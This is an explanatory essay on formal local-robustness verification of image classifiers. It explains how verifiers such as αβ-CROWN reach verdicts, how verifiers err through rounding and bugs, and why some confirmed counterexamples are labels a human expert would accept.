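# Why formal local-robustness verifiers report counterexamples that a human expert would not count as bugs

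## What does a local-robustness verifier check, and what does its counterexample prove?

Neural network verification applies mathematical proof to neural networks. Unlike a test, which runs a network on a finite list of inputs, a verification result covers every input in some region. The most studied property is robustness, which requires that a small change to the input leave the output unchanged. For image classifiers, the usual form is local robustness, which requires the network to keep its answer on every image that can be made from one starting image by changing each pixel value by at most a small amount.

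A local-robustness verifier is a program that tries to determine whether altering an image can change a network's answer. It may prove that the answer never changes, or it may find an altered image on which it does, called a counterexample. In ordinary software verification, a counterexample is roughly a bug report. This is less clear with image classifiers, because some altered images look enough like the network's new answer that a human expert would accept it. This can happen even when the verifier works correctly, because of what it checks.

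*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) begins by contrasting neural networks with older software. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program computes the factorial function, which was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat in a picture, which is why people train a network to do it. Verification researchers therefore pick properties that they can write down. Robustness is attractive because it is generic and can be stated without knowing anything about cats.

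### The property

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image classifier is a function f that takes this list and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The network's label for an image x is the class with the largest logit, written argmax f(x). Many networks then convert the logits to probabilities, but this preserves their order, so the label stays the same.

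The size of a "small change" is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest amount by which any single pixel value changes. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change, measured in the chosen norm, allowed to the original image, called the seed image x₀. The ball B(x₀, ε) is the set of all images within that budget. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) also restrict the ball to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the valid range.

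Under ℓ∞ the ball is a box, in which each pixel value can vary within its own interval, independently of the rest. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, common limits on the change to each value are 2/255 and 8/255, or two and eight brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Each change is small, but all 3,072 values in a photograph can change by the full amount at the same time.

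Now let t be the network's own label for the seed image, t = argmax f(x₀). The network is locally robust at x₀ if

f_t(x) − f_i(x) > 0 for every x in B(x₀, ε) and every class i ≠ t.

The smallest of these differences at a given x is the margin at x. Local robustness then comes down to one inequality: the minimum of the margin over the ball is above zero. A counterexample is an image in the ball where some other class has overtaken t. (An exact tie also breaks the strict inequality.)

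Jia and Rinard define the property using the network's own label for the seed image, as do Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the label recorded in the dataset. The two versions are equivalent when the network classifies the seed correctly. When the network misclassifies the seed, the dataset version fails because the seed itself is a counterexample, but the own-label version may still hold. If it does, it certifies that the network gives the same wrong label across the whole ball. Verified accuracy, the figure that papers usually quote, avoids this problem because it counts only test images that the network classifies correctly and on which a verifier has proved local robustness. In both versions, the seed image alone determines which label the network must give everywhere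 in the ball.

For example, a made-up classifier with two pixels and two classes has logits f₁(x) = x₁ and f₂(x) = x₂ + 0.05. At the seed image (0.50, 0.40), the logits are 0.50 and 0.45, so the label is class 1 and the margin is 0.05. In general, the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.05. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the margin by 2ε.

- With ε = 0.02 the smallest margin in the ball is 0.01, so the network is locally robust.
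- With ε = 0.03 it is −0.01. The network reaches that value at (0.47, 0.43), where the logits are 0.47 and 0.48 and the label is class 2. That point is a counterexample.

Whether a point counts as a violation also depends on the norm and the budget ε, both of which somebody chose. The point (0.47, 0.43) lies 0.03 from the seed in ℓ∞ but about 0.042 from it in ℓ2. Under ℓ2 with the same ε = 0.03, the smallest margin is 0.05 − 0.03√2, or about 0.008, so the property holds.

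### How a verifier reaches its verdict

We cannot do this arithmetic by inspection for real networks. They alternate linear layers with simple nonlinear functions, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Every ReLU whose input can take either sign somewhere in the ball may put a kink in the margin, and a network can have many thousands of them. The tool αβ-CROWN, from a team at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is a good guide to current practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won the latest round of the field's annual contest.

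Verifiers run the methods that need less computation first, so they often begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample before any attempt at proof. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts somewhere in the ball, computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a step that way, pulls the result back if it has left the ball, and repeats, often from many random starting points. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.03, one full-sized step lands on (0.47, 0.43). If the attack finds an image with a different label, the verifier can stop. If it doesn't, the ball may still contain one, because the attack has tried only finitely many points.

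The verifier next computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball. If the bound is positive, this proves that the network is robust there. The simplest method pushes an interval for each pixel through the network layer by layer. In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.02, the first logit lies in [0.48, 0.52] and the second in [0.43, 0.47], so their difference is at least 0.48 − 0.47 = 0.01. This bound is exact, but in deeper networks the bound is usually lower than the true minimum because the method ignores that two neurons depend on the same pixels.

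Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build some of their test networks around this loss. Two neurons receive the same quantity s, each with a different constant added. To put numbers on it, suppose the margin is

0.2 + ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s − 0.1),

and s runs from −1 to 1 over the ball. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, so the true margin never drops below 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated. It pairs the smallest value of the first (0) with the largest value of the second (0.9) and arrives at a lower bound of −0.7.

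αβ-CROWN relies on a tighter method, linear bound propagation. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network in place of plain numbers, so that some of the shared dependence on s cancels. It then tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent, which is the part that the α in the name stands for. For the margin above, the best bound of this kind is −0.205. That is a large improvement, and still negative.

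A negative bound may mean that a counterexample exists, or only that the straight lines enclose outputs the network can never produce. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes how verifiers check for a real counterexample. The bounding step also produces a candidate input, and the verifier runs the real network on it. If the network violates the property there, the search ends. Otherwise, the candidate was a false alarm, and the verifier moves on to branch and bound.

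Branch and bound splits a hard problem into easier ones. The verifier picks a ReLU whose input could have either sign and treats the two cases separately. In the example it can split on the sign of s − 0.1. Where that is positive, both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, s cancels completely, and the margin is exactly 0.4. Where it is negative, the second ReLU outputs zero, the first outputs at least zero, and the margin is at least 0.2. The two cases cover everything and both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. (The β in αβ-CROWN refers to its way of feeding such case distinctions back into the bounds.)

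Zhang and colleagues trace a run that instead ends with a real counterexample. Their network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and the property sets a minimum for its single output. The first bound is −2.1, and the candidate counterexample is a false alarm. Splitting the problem gives two sub-problems, which both produce false alarms. Of the four sub-problems on the next level, two have a bound of 0.4 and need no more work, and one has a bound of −0.3 and produces another false alarm. The last has a bound of −1.4 and produces a candidate on which the network does violate the property, so the run stops.

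Ren and colleagues explain that the procedure must end because once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU input, only a linear problem remains and there is nothing left to split. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in either a proof or a counterexample. Computing bounds without splitting is incomplete because it may produce neither. A complete method can take a long time, since K ReLUs allow up to 2^K combinations of signs.

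A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the tool has proved local robustness for the seed image, "violated" means it has found a counterexample, and "undecided" means it ran out of time or used an incomplete method that could not settle the question. Undecided cases are not rare, even for the strongest tool. Ladner and colleagues report a run of αβ-CROWN on six robustly trained image classifiers, with 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, at ε = 2/255, accuracy was 85.37%, verified accuracy 60.28% and the timeout rate 14.33%. Subtracting the last two figures from the first leaves about 11% of the test images, on which the network classified the seed correctly but the tool found a counterexample.

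Counterexamples seem to be easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 contest, runs PGD, then linear bounds, and never splits. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for αβ-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. The comparison is rough, because the benchmarks cover much more than image classification and SuperSimple took part in fewer of them. Still, PGD appears to be enough to produce most "violated" verdicts.

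### When the tool is wrong

A verifier's verdict can mislead because the tool analyzed the network incorrectly, or because the analysis was correct but the property is a poor match for what people want. An expert who dismisses a genuine counterexample is objecting to the property, so it helps to know first how often the tools make errors.

A verifier can report a spurious counterexample, which is an image on which the real network does not change its label, or give a false proof, which is a "verified" verdict for a ball that contains a counterexample. Loose bounds alone should cause neither error if the tool tests each candidate on the real network before reporting it. The remaining causes are rounding, numerical tolerances and bugs in the verifier.

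Rounding matters because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round after nearly every operation. Jia and Rinard used this to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They dimmed a test image to a brightness at which MIPVerify could still prove robustness, but a further change of less than one part in ten million would have made the proof fail. They then found the image in the ball with the smallest margin and added similarly tiny random changes until accumulated rounding error changed the label. This produced an image inside the ball that the running network classified differently, although the verifier had reported that no such image existed. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so they had to search separately for each one.

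Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and built networks that detect and exploit features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its arithmetic. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Both attacks require someone to seek out the boundary or tamper with the network, so they don't measure how often rounding makes a verdict wrong in ordinary use.

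Tolerances, the small allowances that programs make for rounding, can also create disagreements. At ε = 0.0249 the two-pixel network is locally robust, with 0.0002 to spare. A checker that allows each pixel an extra 0.0002 would accept the point (0.4749, 0.4251) as a counterexample. Earlier rounds of the competition allowed this kind of tolerance, so one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct, as Ladner and colleagues point out. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. If a counterexample satisfies the output constraint only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges do not use the counterexample to overturn another tool's proof.

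To find bugs one needs test cases with known answers, and until recently the field had few. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks on synthetic data and planted 206 counterexamples in them. They kept only those that strong attacks failed to find, so that a verifier would have to get past its own attack stage and attempt a proof. Any "verified" verdict on these cases is certainly false. Three established tools produced some:

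- On one network with an average-pooling layer and nine hidden counterexamples, αβ-CROWN reported "verified" for all nine in one of its splitting modes and for six in the other. NeuralSAT did so for nine and three. Both tools used a library that silently assumed the pooling window moves by exactly its own width. Its developers have since corrected this.
- The 2023 version of Marabou reported "verified" for 19 of 20 cases on two small vision transformers, and also failed on a network with a different activation function. Its developers suspect the link to an external solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

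A fourth tool, PyRAT, made no false claim on the networks it supported, and neither did the 2024 version of Marabou. On most of the other networks, no tool made an error.

Troxell and colleagues approached the question from the opposite side, with 225 cases in which a mathematical argument guarantees local robustness. Here any "violated" verdict is false. They ran five verifiers:

| Verifier | Verified (correct) | Violated (false) | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
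|---|---|---|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

That makes eight false violations among 773 definite answers, or about 1%, on cases that Troxell and colleagues designed to be difficult. They attribute many of the errors to numerical tolerances. Some arose when they set ε to 0.999 times the exact radius at which the label first changes. In the two-pixel example, that would be ε = 0.024975, which leaves a margin of 0.00005.

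In a separate check with cases that were not robust, the same team found a false proof of robustness from one popular verifier. A search for counterexamples to local robustness tries each rival class in turn, checking whether the label can become 2, then 3, and so on. The verifier appeared to keep only the result for the last class it tried, so it would discard a counterexample from an earlier class whenever the last class had none. The developers have fixed this too.

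The competition gives a rough idea of error rates in wider use, and they vary so much that how far to trust a verdict depends on which tool produced it. The competition's count of incorrect results also includes violations reported without a counterexample. In 2026, αβ-CROWN had one incorrect result and 3,164 solved instances, while NeuralSAT had 94 and 2,637. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 incorrect results, and its author blames part of its poor showing on a late bug in the code that processes counterexamples.

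### What a confirmed counterexample establishes

A false proof of robustness is hard to catch without test problems whose answers are known in advance, but anyone can quickly check a counterexample. They confirm that every pixel value is between 0 and 1 and that the image is within ε of the seed, then run the network on it and see which logit is largest. For this reason, when two tools disagree, the competition puts the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation. An image that passes the check is a real counterexample, however loose the verifier's bounds or buggy its code. The one reservation is that if the logits are nearly tied, the label may flip back on other hardware. Ladner and colleagues concede that no test of such images is independent of the implementation.

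The check establishes that there is an image x in B(x₀, ε) with argmax f(x) ≠ argmax f(x₀). In the two-pixel case, the network gives label 1 at (0.50, 0.40) and label 2 at (0.47, 0.43), which is within 0.03 of the first point. This claim refers only to the network, the seed image, the norm and the budget, and not to what the altered image shows. An expert might therefore consider label 2 a mistake at (0.47, 0.43) or accept it. Replacing the network's label for x₀ with the dataset label does not settle the question, because whoever supplied the dataset label saw only x₀.

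## When would an expert accept the network's new label?

To decide whether the network made a mistake on the altered image, someone has to look at the image and say which labels are reasonable. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) model the expert as an oracle, a function O that takes an image and returns the set of labels the expert would accept. The set can contain several labels because some images resemble more than one class. For a badly written digit, it might be {4, 9}.

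Write N(x) for the network's label for x, and let x′ be a counterexample for the seed image x₀. Then x′ is

- a false positive if N(x′) ∈ O(x′), so the expert accepts the network's label for x′
- a true positive if N(x′) ∉ O(x′), so the expert rejects it.

A "positive" here is a report of a bug. A false positive is still a real counterexample, because the network does change its label.

Afzal and colleagues take their examples from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and use αβ-CROWN as the verifier. For one seed that the network classifies as 0, the verifier found an altered image that the network classifies as 6. The altered image looks like a 6 but could still be a 0, so they set O(x′) = {0, 6} and count the counterexample as a false positive. They treat a 2 that the network relabels as 1 the same way, because either label is reasonable for the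 altered image. In a third case, the network changes the label from 1 to 3, but a person would still read the digit as a 1. Here O(x′) = {1}, so the counterexample is a true positive, as is a 2 that the network relabels as 3.

Whether a change of label from 2 to 3 is a bug depends on the particular image. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) describes an MNIST 2 that could become a 7 without its bottom stroke, or a 3 with extra white pixels in the middle. An expert might accept the label 3 for the 2 with added pixels and still reject it for the image that αβ-CROWN found.

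### The answers an expert could give

Suppose the network's label changes from a to b. The main possibilities are:

| Labels the expert accepts for x′ | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both a and b | A 0 that could now be a 0 or a 6 | False positive |
| Only b | A 3 that has turned into a clear 9 | False positive |
| Only a | A 1 that still looks like a 1, which the network reads as 3 | True positive |
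| None | A smudge | Needs a separate rule |

The definition settles the first three rows, based only on whether b is in the set. If the expert accepts only some third label, the counterexample is a true positive, even though the network's old answer would have been just as wrong.

Local robustness is too strict when the expert accepts both labels, because it forbids one of two reasonable answers. The other kind of false positive, where the expert accepts only b, reveals a worse problem, because the network could have satisfied the property at x′ only by giving the wrong answer.

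Afzal and colleagues' formula and wording conflict on the "none" row. The formula allows O to return any set of labels, including the empty one. Since b can't belong to an empty set, every counterexample in this row would be a true positive. But they say that the oracle assigns "one or more labels", which rules the case out. The case can't arise in their experiments, where a group of classifiers stands in for the expert. If too few classifiers agree on any label, Afzal and colleagues lower the number that must agree until some label qualifies.

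Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, says an image may have no true label because experts disagree about it or because it is unrealistic. A set of labels can represent disagreement, but it is less useful for an image that resembles no class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use an oracle that returns a single label, or a "garbage class" for images that nobody can label. They require a robust classifier to match the oracle only where the oracle returns a real class.

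That seems a better rule than counting the smudge as a bug. An ordinary classifier has to choose some class, so under the literal formula any answer would be wrong, whether or not the label changed. Counting these images separately, as neither true nor false positives, would be more informative. The exception is a system that can decline to answer, which an expert could reasonably blame for not doing so. Even then, somebody has to decide how long the expert may look at the image. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) cites work on images confusing enough that a person with limited time might well answer "I do not know".

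### Judging the seed or the counterexample

The formal definition depends on what the expert would accept for x′, but Afzal and colleagues argue informally from both x′ and the seed. They first defend the change from 0 to 6 by saying that the counterexample looks like a 6. Later they say that the seed itself resembles both digits, and that it is therefore unreasonable to forbid the network to answer 6.

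They also propose a modified property that takes the labels accepted for the seed and allows them throughout the ball. In one example the seed could be a 1 or a 7, and the network reads it as 7. The verifier first finds an image that the network reads as 1. When they tell it to look for a label other than 1 or 7, it finds an image that the network reads as 8, which they call a true positive. Under the formal definition, this is correct only if an expert who looks at the new image rejects 8. (When they checked such images by hand, a few were still false positives.)

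The two tests give the same result if the expert accepts the same labels everywhere in the ball. If not, they can disagree in either direction. In an invented example, only the bar at the top distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The expert accepts only 1 if the bar's brightness is below 0.25, only 7 if it is above 0.35, and either label from 0.25 to 0.35. Image A has a bar of brightness 0.33, so the expert accepts {1, 7}. Image B has a bar of brightness 0.38, so the expert accepts only {7}. The images are otherwise identical, so each lies in the other's ℓ∞ ball of radius ε = 0.05.

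- Let A be the seed, and suppose the network labels A as 7 and B as 1. Someone who judges by the seed would dismiss B, because a 1 was acceptable for A. But B is clearly a 7, so it is a true positive.
- Now let B be the seed, and suppose a different network labels B as 7 and A as 1. Someone who judges by the seed would report A as a bug, because B is clearly a 7. But A could be a 1, so it is a false positive.

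The first mistake is probably more serious, because it dismisses a real error. That network switched from 7 to 1 when the bar got brighter, though a brighter bar should make the image look more like a 7. The formal definition correctly uses x′, because x′ is the image that the network labelled. Using the seed is a practical choice, since a verifier needs a fixed list of permitted labels before it starts, and nobody can write down what an expert would say about every image in the ball.

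### Rival definitions of an adversarial example

Machine learning researchers usually call an altered image that fools a network an adversarial example. They don't agree on what counts as fooling it. Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by what they compare the network's new label with. If c(x) is the true label of x, then x′ is an adversarial example under

- the prediction-change definition, if N(x′) ≠ N(x₀)
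- the error-region definition, if N(x′) ≠ c(x′)
- the corrupted-instance definition, if N(x′) ≠ c(x₀).

A verifier that uses the network's own label for the seed looks for a prediction change. One that uses the dataset label looks for a corrupted instance, a name that reflects the idea that the network's task is to recover the label of the original image from a damaged copy. Neither takes account of c(x′). The definitions come apart in simple cases:

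| Case | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 still looks like a 1; the network switches from 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 3 has become a 9; the network switches from 3 to 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A 3 has become a 9; the network still answers 3 | No | Yes | No |
| A 4 still looks like a 4; the network wrongly answered 9 and now answers 4 | Yes | No | No |

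According to Diochnos and colleagues, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree if small changes never alter the true label. For prediction change to agree with them as well, the network must also have labelled the original image correctly. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as when the altered images still look the same to people. When a false positive occurs on a correctly classified seed, either a small change has altered the true label or the image has more than one reasonable label.

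They also consider a classifier that is always right. It has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, because no change to an image can make it err. But it has to change its answer wherever the true label changes, so it can look fragile under either of the other definitions if two classes lie close together.

Diochnos and colleagues showed how large the differences can be by studying a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is "yes" if every bit in some fixed list is 1. The learned rule has the same form but may use a different list. Suppose the true list has 4 bits, and the learned rule requires those 4 and another 36. In a random string about half of the 40 bits are 0, so changing the learned rule's answer from "no" to "yes" takes about 20 flips. About two of the 4 bits on the true list are also 0, and flipping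 only those makes the true answer "yes", while the learned rule's answer almost certainly stays "no". The average distance to a prediction change is therefore about 20 flips, while the average distance to an error is about 2. If the learned rule had used exactly the right 4 bits, about two flips would still change its answer, but no number of flips would produce an error.

They conclude that the error-region definition should be the default, and that the others are approximations for when the true label of x′ is unavailable. A verifier usually doesn't have that label. Tramèr and colleagues similarly explain that the prediction-change definition is popular because the broader definition, which counts any wrong answer, depends on the oracle and is therefore hard to work with.

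Afzal and colleagues' definition of a true positive is close to the error-region definition, with two differences. First, it requires the network's label to have changed, so a network that still outputs 3 after the image has become a 9 doesn't produce a true positive. Second, it replaces the single true label with a set of labels, which matters for the image that could be a 0 or a 6. If c assigns that image only the label 0, the error-region definition counts the network's output of 6 as an error, even though the expert would have accepted it.

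### Counterexamples as explanations

Researchers who work on counterfactual explanations hope to find changes that an expert can recognise. Such an explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. In Freiesleben's example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan.

Verified explanations use a neural network verifier to do this for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues' tool, VeriX, looks for a set of pixels such that, if they stay fixed, no change of up to ε in the others can alter the network's label. It goes through the pixels one at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the network is still robust when that pixel may vary along with all those already found to be irrelevant. If it is, the pixel joins the irrelevant group. If the verifier returns a counterexample,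 the pixel becomes part of the explanation, and VeriX keeps the counterexample as the counterfactual for that pixel. In their worked example with nine pixels, three end up in the explanation, each with its own counterfactual.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) applies a faster version of VeriX to a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST digit at ε = 0.25, De Palma and colleagues praise the pixels with counterfactuals because these pixels "point to an interpretable digit transformation". Someone looking for bugs would see the same interpretable change as a reason to suspect a false positive. This ε is five times the larger of the two values Afzal and colleagues used on MNIST, so the digit can change much more. But neither VeriX nor the faster version requires anyone to check that the new label fits the new image. De Palma and colleagues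 also describe counterfactuals as the result of changes "causing misclassification", which would not be true if the image had really become the digit the network now reports.

In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In both cases, a program searches for the closest input that the network assigns to a different class. They argue that the two differ in what the changes mean to people, who can understand a change in salary but not a change in thousands of separate pixel values.

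Freiesleben replies by considering a perfect digit classifier. The search would still find counterfactuals for it, such as a 9 that looks similar to the original 3, but it could never find an adversarial example because the classifier is never wrong. Adversarial examples must therefore be misclassified, but counterfactuals need not be. This seems correct, and it's compatible with Browne and Swift's point about the search. One program can find both kinds of image, and telling them apart requires a judgment about the true label.

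Few of a verifier's counterexamples are counterfactuals in Freiesleben's sense, because a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different label, and a verifier stops at the first violation it finds. Freiesleben's term "ε-alternative" fits them better, since it covers any input within the perturbation budget that receives a different label. Adversarial examples are the ε-alternatives that the network misclassifies.

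Whether an expert's acceptance of the new label is desirable depends on the purpose of the search. In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) consider a bank whose model recommends a decision on each loan but whose human experts make the final one. An applicant who follows the model's advice and changes its recommendation gains nothing if the experts still refuse the loan. Leemann and colleagues therefore look for changes after which the experts agree with the model's new recommendation. This is the same condition that makes a counterexample a false positive, except that it allows only one true label.

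They also tested whether programs designed to attack models find fewer such changes than those designed to explain models. They used four tables of data about people, on subjects such as credit and law school grades, and simulated the experts with a majority vote among the five most similar past cases. PGD, the attack that many verifiers run first, was usually one of the two best methods for finding changes that the simulated experts accepted. These tables have far fewer features than an image has pixels, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers. Still, it suggests that an expert may accept some of the counterexamples that attacks find.

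## Why can a small change to an image make another label reasonable?

A clear 3 can change gradually into a clear 5, and at some point the reasonable label changes too. If a seed image is near such a point, a small change can move it past that point, and an expert will then accept the network's new label. How often this happens depends on how close the seeds are to these points and on the size of the perturbation budget.

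### The boundary argument

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2025) show that any classifier that takes real numbers as input and uses at least two labels fails to be locally robust at some input, however small ε is. In a longer version of the paper, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) prove this by drawing a straight line between an input with label a and another with label b. The label must change somewhere along the line, so the line contains a point z such that every ball around z, however small, contains inputs with different labels.

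One example is a classifier that takes a single number as input. After training on five examples, it answers 0 below a threshold of about 0.6946 and 1 above it. The training example nearest the threshold is 0.7, so the classifier is locally robust at all five examples for any ε below 0.0054. At the threshold itself, it is not robust for any ε.

They also looked for such points in real networks. They gave the verifier Marabou two copies of a network and had it search for two inputs, within ε of each other, that the copies label differently. For three networks Marabou found a pair even at ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness step in an image file. On the MNIST network this took less than two seconds. (Marabou ran out of time on two convolutional networks.)

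The argument still holds when brightness is limited to the 256 levels that image files store, as long as ε is at least 1/255. If each step can change every pixel by up to one level, at most 255 steps turn any image into any other. When the two images have different labels, the label must change in at least one of those steps.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that the usual experiments cannot settle whether a network is robust, because researchers pick their seeds from a dataset and may well miss the points where robustness fails. They write of the annual verification competition that "any results indicating that NNs are robust are necessarily incorrect". That is true if the results are read as claims about every possible input, but a network can still be robust at the seeds that were checked. For example, the one-number classifier is robust at 0.7 for ε = 0.005, regardless of what happens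 at 0.6946.

The argument doesn't depend on neural networks, so it applies to people too. A perfectly consistent labeller who gives every image exactly one label must still switch labels somewhere between the 3 and the 5, and so is not locally robust there. A network that always agreed with this labeller would look fragile at the same points, like the perfect classifier that Diochnos and colleagues consider, and better training could not change that.

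However, the labeller might not switch directly from 3 to 5. If the images in the middle are an unreadable blend, the label goes from 3 to "not a digit" and only later to 5, and an expert would have no reason to accept 5 as a label for those middle images. So the argument proves that human labels change somewhere, but not that they change directly from one digit to another, and it doesn't show how many seeds lie near the change.

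### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

Tramèr and colleagues define a quantity that measures how near a seed lies to another class. Let O(x) be the labeller's single label for x, let y be the label of the seed, and let ⊥ stand for the garbage class of images that nobody can label. Then

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that turns x into a recognisable member of another class. If the budget exceeds ε*(x), the ball around x contains an image for which x's label is wrong, but local robustness still requires the network to give that label.

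In the previous section's invented example, only a bar at the top distinguishes the 7 from a 1. Suppose the ideal labeller switches from 7 to 1 when the bar's brightness falls below 0.30. For a seed whose bar has brightness 0.38, ε*(x) is then about 0.08 under ℓ∞, provided that no other change alters the label sooner. The expert in that example accepted either label once the brightness had fallen to 0.35, a change of only 0.03. False positives can therefore begin at budgets well below ε*(x).

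A norm cannot measure differences in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the labeller if, for every seed image, all images of the seed's class are closer to the seed than any image outside that class. Otherwise, the two are misaligned.

Under ordinary norms such as ℓ2, an image that deserves a new label can be closer to the seed than one that deserves the same label. Suppose the seed is a 1 drawn as a white vertical line on black, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. Adding a bar of 20 white pixels at the top makes it a 7, at an ℓ2 distance of √20, or about 4.5. Moving the original line two pixels to the right turns 40 white pixels black and 40 black pixels white, at a distance of √80, or about 8.9. The shifted image is still a 1, but it is twice as far from the seed as the 7.

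No single budget works for this seed. With ε = 4, the property does not cover the shifted 1, so a network could mislabel it and still pass. With ε = 9, the property covers the shifted 1 but also requires the network to label the 7 as a 1. If the network labels the 7 correctly, the verifier reports a false positive. If it labels the 7 as a 1, the 7 is an invariance adversarial example, an image that people label differently from the seed but the network does not.

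A better distance might seem to be the solution, but Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The idea of the proof is short:

- Given an aligned distance, keep one labelled image from each class. To classify a new image, find the nearest of these. It must have the right label, because under an aligned distance all images of the same class are closer than any others. Ten labelled digits would be enough to read every digit perfectly.
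- Given a perfect classifier, define the distance between two images as 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't. This distance is aligned.

Verification does not require alignment. Even under a crude norm, the ball around a seed x contains no images of another class if ε is smaller than ε*(x). But finding ε*(x) also requires knowing how the labeller would classify images that nobody has looked at.

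### Seeds that are already ambiguous

An expert may accept two labels for the seed itself, as with the MNIST digit that could be a 1 or a 7, so almost no change is needed. Afzal and colleagues found false positives more often on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. They suggest that more MNIST images resemble several classes, but they did not test this explanation.

*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) gives two more cases. In the first, a network labels an MNIST image a 4 with a confidence of 23.56%, and its second choice is 9. At ε = 0.05, αβ-CROWN finds an altered version that the network labels 9 with a confidence of 21.18%. In the second, the label changes from 7, with a confidence of 23.18%, to 9. These confidences are not far above 10%, which a network with no information would give each of the ten classes. But low confidence does not show that an image is ambiguous, because a poorly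 trained network may be unsure about a digit that any person can read.

Probably only a small minority of MNIST digits are ambiguous. When Tramèr and colleagues showed people 100 unaltered MNIST test images, everyone agreed on the label for 98 of them, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. This may understate the ambiguity, since each person gave only one answer per image, and someone who answered 4 might also have accepted 9.

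Even a clear photograph can have more than one correct label. If it shows a dog beside a cat, both "dog" and "cat" are right, but a single-label dataset records only one. If a slight change to the image moves the network's output from "dog" to "cat", the verifier reports a false positive.

The recorded label can also be plainly wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found several such errors while measuring distances between images. In SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, one training image appears twice, labeled once as 1 and once as 5. Another image is labeled 1 but should be labeled 5. In Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of the classes from the photograph collection ImageNet, three images each appear twice, labeled once as a cat and once as a dog.

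These are very few errors for training sets of 73,257 and 257,748 images, but Yang and colleagues were not counting label errors. They noticed these because a nearly identical image had a different label. A mislabelled image without such a near-duplicate would not have stood out.

A wrong label can cause a false positive under either version of the property. If the property requires the dataset label, a network that classifies the image correctly fails on the unaltered seed. If it instead requires the label the network gives the seed, a network that has learned the wrong label fails when a small change to the image makes it output the correct one.

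### Budgets that alter the content

A clear seed can also produce a false positive if the budget is large enough to change what the image shows. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background. An ℓ∞ budget of ε can brighten a black pixel to at most ε and darken a white pixel to no less than 1 − ε.

At ε = 0.05, the larger of Afzal and colleagues' two MNIST budgets, no pixel can change by more than 5% of its range. Turning a clear 0 into a 6 would require a new stroke across black pixels. Those pixels can only reach a brightness of 0.05, while the existing strokes stay at 0.95 or above, so nobody would read the result as a 6. If an expert accepts the label 6 after such a change, the seed must already have looked something like a 6. False positives at this budget therefore suggest ambiguous seeds.

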